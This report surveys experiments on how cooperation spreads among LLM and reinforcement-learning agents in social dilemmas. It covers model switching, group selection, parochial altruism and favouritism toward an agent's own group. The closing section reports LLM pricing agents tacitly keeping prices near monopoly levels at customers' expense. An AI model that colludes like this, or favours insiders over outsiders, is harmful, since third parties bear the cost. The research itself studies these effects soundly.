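Letting agents see successful peers hardly helped on its own, and it seems to have shortened survival when agents could also vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitated short-term winners, especially in groups that started out selfish. The initially selfish groups lasted 38.2 rounds on average with voting alone.

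A vote may help because all members receive the new rule at once, so no agent has to start fishing less on its own. But voting didn't work for every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because agents that fish too little can starve.

### Switching to better-performing models

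Users can also copy success by switching to a more successful model. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. The developers have since released newer models.

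The researchers played each dilemma once as it stood and then with one of several additions:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players see a record of their new partner's behaviour.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, and its choices depend on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

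Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who gradually switch to models that earn more. A model's share of the population grew if the model earned more than average and shrank if it earned less. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Addition | Equal shares of all six models | After users have switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
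| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |

The same kind of copying thus removed the little cooperation in the plain dilemmas but made cooperation nearly universal under three of the additions (repetition, mediation and contracts). In the plain dilemmas, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games, so it earned the least and users abandoned it. With these three additions, models that cooperated with each other earned more than those that played erratically.

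The rankings changed in this process because the mix of models changed, while each model's behaviour stayed the same. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second when all six models were equally common, but second to last once the population had shifted. Across all four dilemmas with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning initially averaged 1.14, which is more than universal cooperation would give it and was possible only at the expense of others. After the shift, it earned 1.00. A model's success in a mixed population therefore poorly predicts how well it does once others have copied the winners.

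The starting population also made repetition look effective. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only when more than about 25% of the population plays it. The six models were already getting more than half of the possible gain from cooperation, so the population probably began well above that threshold.

Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation worked worst, and that information about partners' earlier partners made it less effective. Vallinder and Hughes had found the opposite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cooperation increased less when donors saw only one previous donation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly. They also found that models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which is hard to reconcile with indirect reciprocity.

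### Whether agents respond to payoffs at all

In most of these experiments, the agents' strategies change through selection or a copying formula. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 3,950 games to examine whether agents would also adjust to payoffs by themselves.

Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 (20 per player if split equally), they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120 when p is higher.

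The researchers tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all six players used the same model, four of the five contributed close to 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed far more. Four of the five, including Grok, also contributed when there was no risk and every unit they contributed was lost. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

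Misunderstanding the game does not always explain this behavior. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the strategy with the higher expected payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, yet they still contributed about the same amount at each risk level. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude, Gemini and Qwen contributed much less at zero risk. Even with this prompt, only GPT contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

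The models reacted to other players. In games with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and risk explained at most 5%. But the models' reactions rarely maximised their payoffs. Only 186 of 1,000 such games followed the best course, which in all 186 was the equal split. When its partners never contributed, Qwen still contributed an average of 12 units after the target was out of reach.

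These agents thus follow habits that vary with the other agents around them but hardly with the stakes. However, the test concerns incentives more than learning from experience, because an agent receives its payoff only at the end of a game and starts the next game with no memory of it. An agent that remembered many games, or whose operator fine-tuned it on the results, might well adapt.

#### Whom agents compare themselves with

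Copying can change which habits are common even if agents don't adjust their contributions. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from games between different models to simulate users who compare results and copy one another's choice of model. They simulated populations of 6, in which everyone plays in the same group, and of 30, in which players form random groups.

With 6 players, copying favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the other players in its group. At p = 0.9, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 players and p at 0.5 or 0.9, copying favoured Gemini, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share.

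A simplified example shows why. Six Gemini players contribute 20 units each, reach the target and keep 20. If a Qwen player replaces one of them and contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, as Qwen often did, the pool ends at 118, short of the target. With p = 0.9, each Gemini player then keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen player keeps 2.2, so anyone copying the most successful player in that group would copy Qwen.

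In a population of 30 with one Qwen player, a Gemini player is in the same group as the Qwen player only 17% of the time. A Gemini player's expected payoff in this population is 16.9 units, while the Qwen player's is still 2.2. The Qwen player does as much damage as in the smaller population, but most Gemini players are unaffected because they are in other groups.

The tables in the larger population don't compete with or copy one another, so this isn't cultural group selection. Agents only have to compare themselves with others outside their own table. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations. The result for the larger population also depended on which models were available and how strongly payoffs affected copying.

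### The experiments compared

The studies differ in how easily cooperation can start. In the 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once about one player in 2,000 uses it. The aggressive GPT-4o strategies sometimes cooperated with each other, which raised the threshold to about a third. Populations with an aggressive majority are the closest these experiments come to a high-defection dilemma, and aggression usually won in them. In the donor game, Claude agents began by giving away about half of what they had, so its outcome is weak evidence about populations in which most agents defect at first.

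| Study | Game | What agents or users copy | Whom they copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Donor game with changing partners | Written strategies, with modifications | The richer half | Cooperation grew in three of five Claude runs, but not reliably with Gemini or GPT-4o |
| Willis and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, 1,000 rounds | An attitude and its strategies | Any player, more often a high earner | Aggression rarely won from an even start, but often from a majority |
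| Zúñiga Bolívar, US models | The same | The same | The same | Similar, with large differences between models |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models | The same | The same | The same | Similar, but with noise, aggression exceeded its starting share more often |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Diner's dilemma with punishment | One of four fixed strategies | A random agent, more often if it did better | Defectors won unless the researchers set high penalties |
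| Gupta and colleagues | Shared fish stock | Whatever they take from reports about peers | A few random peers | Peers' results helped little, and voting helped more |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four dilemmas, with and without additions | The choice of model | Models that earn more than average | Nearly full cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts, and defection without them |
| Huynh and colleagues | Collective-risk game | The choice of model | A random agent, more often if it did better | The lowest contributor won at a single table, and a fair-share model in a larger population at moderate and high risk |

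## Experiments in which AI agents are selected or compete in groups

Most experiments so far that put AI agents in groups, including the largest one, do not test cultural group selection. The players either meet in groups that dissolve after each game or belong to rival teams that never copy or replace one another.

### 512 users and their assistants

In a 2026 experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users, each running an AI assistant. They asked three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a Collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. The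 programs then played the games without further input from the models, which made such a large population affordable.

All three games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the round before:

- **Public goods:** the game with multiplier 2 from the start of this report.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 units in a round if at least half of the group contributes. Players who don't contribute get 1 unit more than those who do.
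- **Common pool:** players harvest a stock that regrows. Greedy players take twice as much as restrained ones. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone is restrained, and disappears after one round if everyone is greedy.

The collective-risk game isn't strictly a social dilemma, because a player whose contribution is the last one needed gains by making it.

Each generation has four steps:

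1. Users play four games in randomly drawn groups. The groups have 4 members in one set of runs and 64 in another.
2. Each user compares its total payoff with that of one other user, chosen at random from the whole population, and may copy that user's model and attitude.
3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Users whose model or attitude changed receive a random strategy from those written for the new combination.

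A user copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the other user's payoff minus the copier's, and payoffs are scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest possible). If β = 1 and the other user earned 0.1 more, the probability is 52.5%.

Willis and colleagues ran this 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

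| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, players earned about 1.65 units per round in groups of 4 and 1.04 in groups of 64. They would have earned 1 unit per round if everyone had defected. In the common-pool game, players harvested about 39 units each over the whole game in small groups and about 10 in large ones.

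The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better. The worst outcome in that game is for contributions to fall one short of the target, because the contributors then get nothing in return. Universal defection in a group of 64 gives 24%, so the large groups got no benefit from the few contributions their members made.

### Whether this is group selection

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why Collective users did better in small groups. A group of 4 is more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of Collective users. If all-Collective groups earn much more than others, the Collective attitude can spread even though Collective users earn less than Selfish ones in most mixed groups.

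However, each group in the experiment lasts for only one game. Users compare themselves with individuals from the whole population, and no group copies or replaces another. The process is therefore payoff-biased imitation between individuals, although they earn their payoffs in groups.

This isn't cultural group selection, though it can be called group selection in a broad sense. The Price equation would attribute part of the change to differences between groups, as it does for Henrich's pairs of tit-for-tat players, and biologists sometimes call it trait-group selection when groups form and dissolve like this.

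The result also doesn't seem to depend on a few lucky groups. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 games per generation instead of 4, so that luck in the draw would average out. In groups of 4, the Collective shares were 40%, 19% and 54%, almost the same as before. At β = 1, the chance of copying rises almost linearly with the difference in payoffs, so the outcome depends on how much each attitude earns on average.

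The Collective shares in small groups also make selection for that attitude look stronger than it was. Random changes of attitude are equally likely in both directions, so about half of the users would be Collective if payoffs had no effect. Relative to that baseline, selection worked against the Collective attitude in the public goods and collective-risk games, even in groups of 4, and favoured it only slightly in the common-pool game.

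### How conditional strategies explain the effect of size

Strict conditional cooperators, who stop cooperating after a single defection, need to make up 30% of the population to spread in groups of 4 and 95% in groups of 64. Most of the strategies the models wrote are more tolerant, and many require only a certain fraction of the group to cooperate. Group size still matters a great deal, because one player's choice rarely changes the outcome in a large group.

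Willis and colleagues present the most typical strategy of each kind for the public goods game. GPT's Collective strategy contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. GPT's Selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last one. In between, it contributes if at least half of the other players contributed in each of the previous two rounds and the number of contributors didn't fall from one to the next.

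The payoffs follow directly from the two programs. Suppose a player in a group of 4 can use either strategy, and its three partners use a mixture of them. Over the 20 rounds it earns:

| Collective players among the three partners | Using the Collective strategy | Using the Selfish strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 37 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 41.5 |

Two Collective players are enough to get the others to cooperate. A player with exactly one Collective partner therefore gains 16.5 units by also playing Collective. With any other number of Collective partners, it loses no more than 1.5 units by doing so. In randomly formed groups of 4, the Collective strategy earns more on average when between about 1% and 82% of the population uses it.

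In a group of 64, cooperation succeeds only if at least 32 players are Collective. One player's choice of strategy changes the outcome only if exactly 31 of the other 63 are Collective, which happens at most about 10% of the time. Otherwise, choosing Collective lowers the player's payoff by about 1 unit if cooperation fails and 3 if it succeeds. On average, the Collective strategy therefore does better only if its share is between about 45% and 48%, and even then the advantage is tiny.

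The actual populations contained hundreds of strategies from three models, so their shares don't match this example. When Willis and colleagues tested the strategies against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds, for instance, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated only 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. But the example shows how small groups can favour cooperation without any group copying another.

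Group size also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Huynh and colleagues, who found that copying across a wider population favoured a fair-share model at moderate and high risk. A population of seven or eight agents was enough, only slightly more than the six who played together. In a group of six, one player's choice could easily decide the outcome, but when 64 players share the consequences, comparing oneself with the whole population doesn't help much.

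Group size can also affect LLM agents independently of payoffs. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, report that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse a model's preferences, and that these effects don't change in proportion to the number of agents. Experiments with four agents may therefore not reliably predict how hundreds will behave.

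### What stronger copying does

In Boyd and colleagues' theory, strong copying helps cooperation by keeping groups different. Willis and colleagues varied the strength of copying, β, but their population has no lasting groups to keep different. Each cell shows the share of Collective users, followed by welfare:

| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53%, 71% | 40%, 65% | 18%, 49% |
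| Collective risk, 4 | 26%, 67% | 18%, 57% | 24%, 56% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61%, 83% | 56%, 91% | 12%, 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23%, 19% | 11%, 4% | 4%, 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24%, 26% | 9%, 23% | 3%, 24% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36%, 24% | 19%, 15% | 6%, 8% |

Stronger copying generally reduced the share of Collective users, and large groups did badly at every strength of copying. Some of the better results under weak copying come from the random changes of attitude, which pull the population back towards an even split.

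The common-pool game with groups of 4 is an exception, since welfare rose to 94% while the share of Collective users fell to 12%. Gemini's Selfish strategies had spread to 87% of the population, and they preserve the stock quite well in small groups. The share of Collective users is an unreliable measure of cooperation because a model may cooperate under a Selfish prompt or defect under a Collective one.

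In the experiment, a user who copies a successful neighbour gets the same model and attitude but a new random strategy, so selection can't spread a particularly good strategy. Willis and colleagues assume this because users usually don't know what strategy their assistant follows. Operators who can copy a successful agent exactly might get different results.

### Rival teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, gave agents lasting groups but no way to copy or replace one another. Their experiment follows the design of Efferson and colleagues, who had combined repeated play with group competition. Six agents, all running the same model, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in one of three tournaments:

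- **Repetition only:** everyone plays everyone else, with the goal of getting the highest personal score.
- **Competition only:** the agents form two teams of three and play only members of the other team. Their goal is the highest team score.
- **Both:** the agents form two teams but play everyone, including teammates. Their goal is the highest personal and team score.

The payoffs were the same as in the 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues studied. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b", so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the models. Every five rounds, each agent wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. Agents could leave a match early and move on to the next opponent.

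Tonini and Galke ran each tournament five times with each of three small open models, all now old. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with the rate for the first round of a match in brackets. In that round, agents had no information about their opponent's identity or team.

| Model | Repetition only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
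| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most when the tournament combined repetition and competition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most under competition alone. Tonini and Galke suspect that the model didn't understand the game well, because it gave the least accurate answers to questions about the rules and the state of play.

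Tonini and Galke tested whether the two mechanisms combined do better than either alone. This is a weaker claim than super-additivity in Efferson and colleagues' sense, which requires the combination to exceed the sum of the two separate results. Only Phi's overall rate meets that requirement, at 43% with both mechanisms, compared with 21% and 13% for each alone.

Even this result is hard to interpret, because the agents' goal changed along with the tournament. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points for their team, versus 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent trying to maximize the team score has no reason to defect against a teammate, so the instruction largely removes the dilemma. The tournament with competition alone also had no matches between teammates, which lowers its overall cooperation rate.

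The first-round results are more interesting because agents couldn't tell whether they were facing a teammate. But two of each agent's five opponents in the combined tournament were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent made more sense there than in the other tournaments.

As in the experiments with people, competition between teams changed how players behaved. It did not affect which strategies survived, because the winning team's strategies were no more likely than others to appear in the next tournament.

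### Motivations that evolve by group results

An older experiment did select for what benefits the group. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind used reinforcement learners, agents that learn by trial and error to obtain more reward. These agents had no language and began without knowledge of the games.

Five agents at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, they earned rewards by collecting apples, but apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so agents could quickly destroy the orchard by picking them all. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

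Wang and colleagues built each agent from two neural networks. A policy network chose the agent's actions, and a much smaller reward network gave it extra rewards or punishments depending on how all five players were doing. These worked like social motivations. For example, an agent might be rewarded when others collected apples, or punished when it had far more than they did.

The policy networks learned during play. On a slower timescale, evolution copied successful networks and made small random changes to them. Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements, starting from a population of 50 agents:

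- **No reward networks:** agents ended up with a total reward of about zero in Cleanup. In Harvest they got about 400, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.
- **Individual reward networks, random groups:** evolution copied the networks of agents that did well for themselves. Results were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.
- **Individual reward networks, sorted groups:** cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents, and results were very good in both games.
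- **Shared reward networks, random groups:** all five players in a game had the same reward network, and evolution copied the networks whose groups earned the most in total. Results were about as good as with sorted groups.

Sorting agents did not help when they lacked reward networks, so they needed both the motivation to cooperate and cooperative partners. Sharing a reward network removed the need to recognise cooperators, and worked as well as an aversion to inequality that researchers had designed by hand for the same games.

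F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, explains why individual and shared networks give different results. When five agents with their own networks meet at random, only about a fifth of the variation in motivation lies between groups, and the more selfish members of each group tend to earn more. When all five share a network, all the variation lies between groups. Selfish agents then have nobody in their group to exploit, and their motivations lose to those that make groups productive.

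Of the experiments discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence that selection on group results can replace defection with cooperation. But the researchers guaranteed the most difficult condition by giving every member of a group the same motivation, so no selfish newcomer could join. A company that runs all its agents on one policy could do the same, but independent users could not.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a typical case of multi-level selection, because policy networks constantly change partners and reward networks. They compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread if the groups that hold it do well, whatever happens to particular members. The comparison is apt, although the agents couldn't abandon a reward network the way people can abandon a norm. The agents also had perfect information about each other's rewards, which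 real agents rarely have.

Later researchers paid more attention to the motivations than to the group selection. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the work among methods that change agents' rewards to give them social preferences.

### Newer experiments with language models

Selection on group results has since reappeared in prompt engineering. *C-Evolve* (2025) describes a way to evolve prompts for teams of language models that vote on answers. The prompts evolve in several mostly isolated populations, called "islands", which keeps them different. Each team contains one prompt from every island, and a prompt's score depends on how well its teams perform.

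These teams don't face a social dilemma, because no member gains by giving a worse answer. In a social dilemma, the scoring method would matter, because a defector would have no advantage over its teammates if agents' chances of being copied depended only on their team's results. An operator who controls the copying can score agents this way quite easily, but independent users have no reason to.

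In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society using LLM agents with different moral dispositions. Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly, while agents that helped everyone or helped those who helped them had the most stable success. The paper cites cultural group selection as background, but the simulation follows the survival of agents within a society, so it is better evidence that cooperation can benefit individuals than that cooperative groups replace others.

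Agents can also copy locally without being divided into groups. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà placed 40 agents on a network where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Agents adjusted their tendency to cooperate by copying successful neighbours, learning from their own payoffs and taking advice from a language model. Cooperation peaked at 80% and recovered within eight steps after the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect. When the language model alone decided how agents changed, cooperation levelled off at 55% and didn't respond to the disruption.

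In de Curtò and de Zarzà's experiments, populations whose average tendency to cooperate began below about 35% ended up with little cooperation, while those that began above it ended up with much more. In a high-defection dilemma, most populations would start below this threshold. Cooperation was 10 percentage points higher with the language model's advice than in the best comparable system without a language model, so copying alone doesn't explain the results.

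### The experiments and the theory's conditions

The table compares five of the studies with the conditions for cultural group selection.

| Study | Lasting groups | Low mixing | Strong copying | Group-level imitation or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | No, new groups for every game | No, users copy anyone in the population | Varied, and stronger copying mostly hurt Collective users | No |
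| Tonini and Galke | Yes, within one tournament | Yes, nobody changes teams | No copying | No |
| Wang and colleagues, shared networks | No, but all members share one motivation | No, new players for every game | Copying of successful networks, strength not varied | Partly, since group results decide which motivations spread |
| *C-Evolve* | Islands last, but members of a team come from different islands | Yes, between islands | Copying of successful prompts | Partly, since team results decide which prompts spread |
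| de Curtò and de Zarzà | No, neighbourhoods overlap | Copying only between neighbours | Combined with own experience and advice | No |

None of these five meets all the conditions. *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest. Vallinder and Hughes, who ran the earlier donor-game experiment, co-wrote it. Huynh and colleagues report that prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, whereas group selection kept them prosocial, as the theory predicts. But keeping prompts prosocial is easier than making them so, and Huynh and colleagues don't say how long the groups lasted or how much they mixed.

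Tewolde and colleagues report that cooperation based on repeated interaction deteriorates drastically when co-players vary. A group that uses a single model might therefore cooperate better than a mixed one, which would give selection between groups larger differences to act on.

Making the groups last wouldn't be enough to sustain cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups. With the two typical GPT strategies, whenever a group cooperates, its Selfish members earn 3 units more per game than its Collective members, because they defect in three of the 20 rounds. If users copied only members of their own group, the Collective strategy would become less common even in groups of 4, where comparison with the whole population had protected it.

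The decline would be slow at first. If a lasting group of 64 started with 90% Collective players and its members copied one another with β = 1, copying and random changes of attitude would together bring the Collective share below half after roughly 70 generations. Cooperation would then collapse, so competition between groups would have to act sooner. Even then, an exact copy of a successful group would include any Selfish members the original had already acquired.

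Group replacement could therefore sustain cooperation here only if it consistently favoured the groups with the most Collective players, or if something else gave the Collective strategy a higher payoff within the group. Punishment has the second effect in the models of human cooperation, but Willis and colleagues' agents can't tell whom to punish.

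## What competition between groups rewards besides cooperation

A group can get ahead of its rivals by cooperating well, but it can also do so by harming them or by taking from the public. The argument that competition may favour such behaviour has four premises:

1. Groups differ in how their members treat outsiders, as well as in how they treat one another.
2. Norms spread from groups that do better than others.
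3. A group can do better at the expense of outsiders.
4. Outsiders can't stop this by retaliating or by taking their business elsewhere.

Where all four are true, competition can spread cooperation within groups and harm to outsiders at the same time.

Suppose two groups earn 10 units each, and then one raids the other. The raiders gain 1 unit and the victims lose 3, so the groups now earn 11 and 7. If groups grow in proportion to their earnings, the raiders' share of the population rises from 50% to 61%, although total earnings have fallen. Even if the raiders lost 1 unit instead of gaining 1, they would still be ahead, by 9 to 7. But such spite works only when there are few groups. With 100 groups, the raiders would fall behind the 98 that neither raid nor are raided. Lehmann and colleagues found that harming can spread within a group by the same logic when agents imitate successful neighbours.

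### Parochial altruism

*Parochial altruism* means helping members of one's own group at a cost to oneself while being hostile to outsiders. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles gave it this name and modelled how it might have evolved. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, assume that people inherit altruism and parochialism through separate genes, which allows four types:

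| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group and trades with outsiders | Contributes to the group, provokes conflict and fights |
| Non-altruist | Contributes nothing and trades with outsiders | Contributes nothing, provokes conflict but doesn't fight |

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant non-altruists at first. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list the steps of each generation:

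1. Each group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. If it is peaceful, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. The side with more of them either wins or gets a draw. On both sides, 14% of the fighters die, and a defeated group loses more people the weaker it was. Children of the winners take the places of the dead.
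3. Each altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares.
4. People with higher payoffs have more children. A quarter of each group then moves to other groups.

For example, if parochial altruists make up 70% of one group and 30% of the other, 40% of hostile meetings lead to war. The stronger group wins 70% of these wars, and each victory wipes out the other group.

Neither altruism nor parochialism does well without the other. Altruists get back less than a tenth of what they give up, and altruistic groups have no more children than others because group size is fixed. Parochial people miss out on trade, and without altruists among them nobody fights. When the traits occur together, parochial people provoke wars that the altruists among them win for the group. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so parochial altruists mostly fight groups that have fewer of them.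 An individual would still have more children by not fighting.

Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in either a peaceful state or a warlike one. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruistic, about 15% are parochial, and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% of people have each trait, and three quarters of meetings are hostile. War in this state kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate that archaeologists and anthropologists have estimated for early societies.

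War favours groups that win, even if their members would have been better off trading. With the model's payoffs, each member of two fully tolerant groups gains 0.026 from trade, while each member of a fully altruistic group in the warlike state gains only 0.01, net of its contribution.

Parochial altruism also becomes more common when groups are smaller and fewer people migrate, because groups then differ more from one another. Cultural group selection needs the same conditions to spread cooperation, so creating them for that purpose may also encourage parochial altruism.

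### Objections to the model

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that they have no evidence for the genes in their model, and that it would need to include learning before it could apply to people today. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. Researchers also dispute whether war was needed for human cooperation to evolve. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and the demands of finding food as other possible origins.

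A cultural version could still be right, and Böhm and colleagues tested it in five studies with 1,121 participants. They measured altruism by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how people divided money between a group member and an outsider, keeping none for themselves.

Football fans who were both altruistic and parochial were the most willing to spend money to harm supporters of a rival club, as the theory predicts. But the two traits didn't rise together in response to conflict. Nyangatom people in Ethiopia who lived near hostile neighbours were more altruistic than those further away, but no more parochial. Americans were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict between two groups, but no more altruistic.

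The mix of types doesn't fit the model well either. Parochial altruists and tolerant non-altruists, the two types that become common in the model, together made up only 22% of all measurements, while tolerant altruists made up 43%. But most participants lived in Germany or the United States, so these results show little about societies where war is frequent.

The models also imply that people in a conflict should give more to their own side and less to the other. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* reports field experiments conducted before, during and after riots in Northern Ireland. In these experiments, conflict was associated with less giving to both sides.

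The fixed group size is perhaps the most important assumption for AI agents. In the model, a group that grows rich from trade can't expand or attract imitators, so groups can compete only through war. Operators of AI agents don't have to rely on war, since they can copy whichever group earns the most.

### Why LLM agents favour their own group

Parochial altruism would require agents to treat insiders and outsiders differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested when they do this, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents, all running the same model, formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Agents then made separate test decisions. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's.

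Chen varied three things:

- **Stakes:** in some tests agents had to give all ten points away, and in others they could keep some.
- **Observed norms:** some agents saw a scripted history in which groups favoured themselves, everyone shared equally, or the agent's own group favoured the other.
- **Reputation:** in one script, groups favoured themselves, but the particular insider had been stingy toward the agent and the particular outsider generous.

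The table gives results for four models. The first three rows show how much a group label or real shared history added to favouritism, and the remaining rows show favouritism after a scripted history.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, agent can't keep points | 6.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Label, agent can keep points | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
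| Shared history, agent can keep points | 3.8 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Groups favoured themselves | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone shared equally | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Own group favoured the other | −5.0 | −9.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Stingy insider, generous outsider | 4.3 | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

A label alone therefore had little effect once giving left the giver with less. Agents responded much more to what they had seen their group do, and this also affected how they treated strangers with the same label. Of the 15 OpenAI models, the 11 stronger ones preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest preferred the group member.

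Chen concludes that agents conform to observed behaviour and have no fixed loyalty to their group. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly always shared equally in real play, so it had no favouritism to copy, but it readily copied favouritism from a script. Groups of identical agents could therefore develop different norms toward outsiders depending on how they begin, and competition could then select among those norms.

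Conflict didn't reliably make agents favour their own group more. In another script, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. GPT-4o's favouritism rose by 2.4 points and GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0, with no general trend across models. The experiment measured sharing rather than aggression, so it shows that LLM agents can learn to favour insiders, but not that they become hostile to outsiders. Rewording the prompt also removed the effect of history in some smaller models.

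### When cooperation harms customers

Agents can harm outsiders without any hostility. Sellers, for example, face a social dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the others but all earn more if prices stay high. When they solve it by keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four LLM agents set prices in a simulated market for 200 periods. Lee told them to maximise long-run profit and showed them the prices of the last 20 periods, but they couldn't communicate. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the agents' joint profit was 2.05. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies and ran each combination 20 times. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the agents captured on average.

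| Models in the market | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT agents weren't competing. Their average price was 2.62, so high that they lost customers, and consumers were worse off than under a monopoly.

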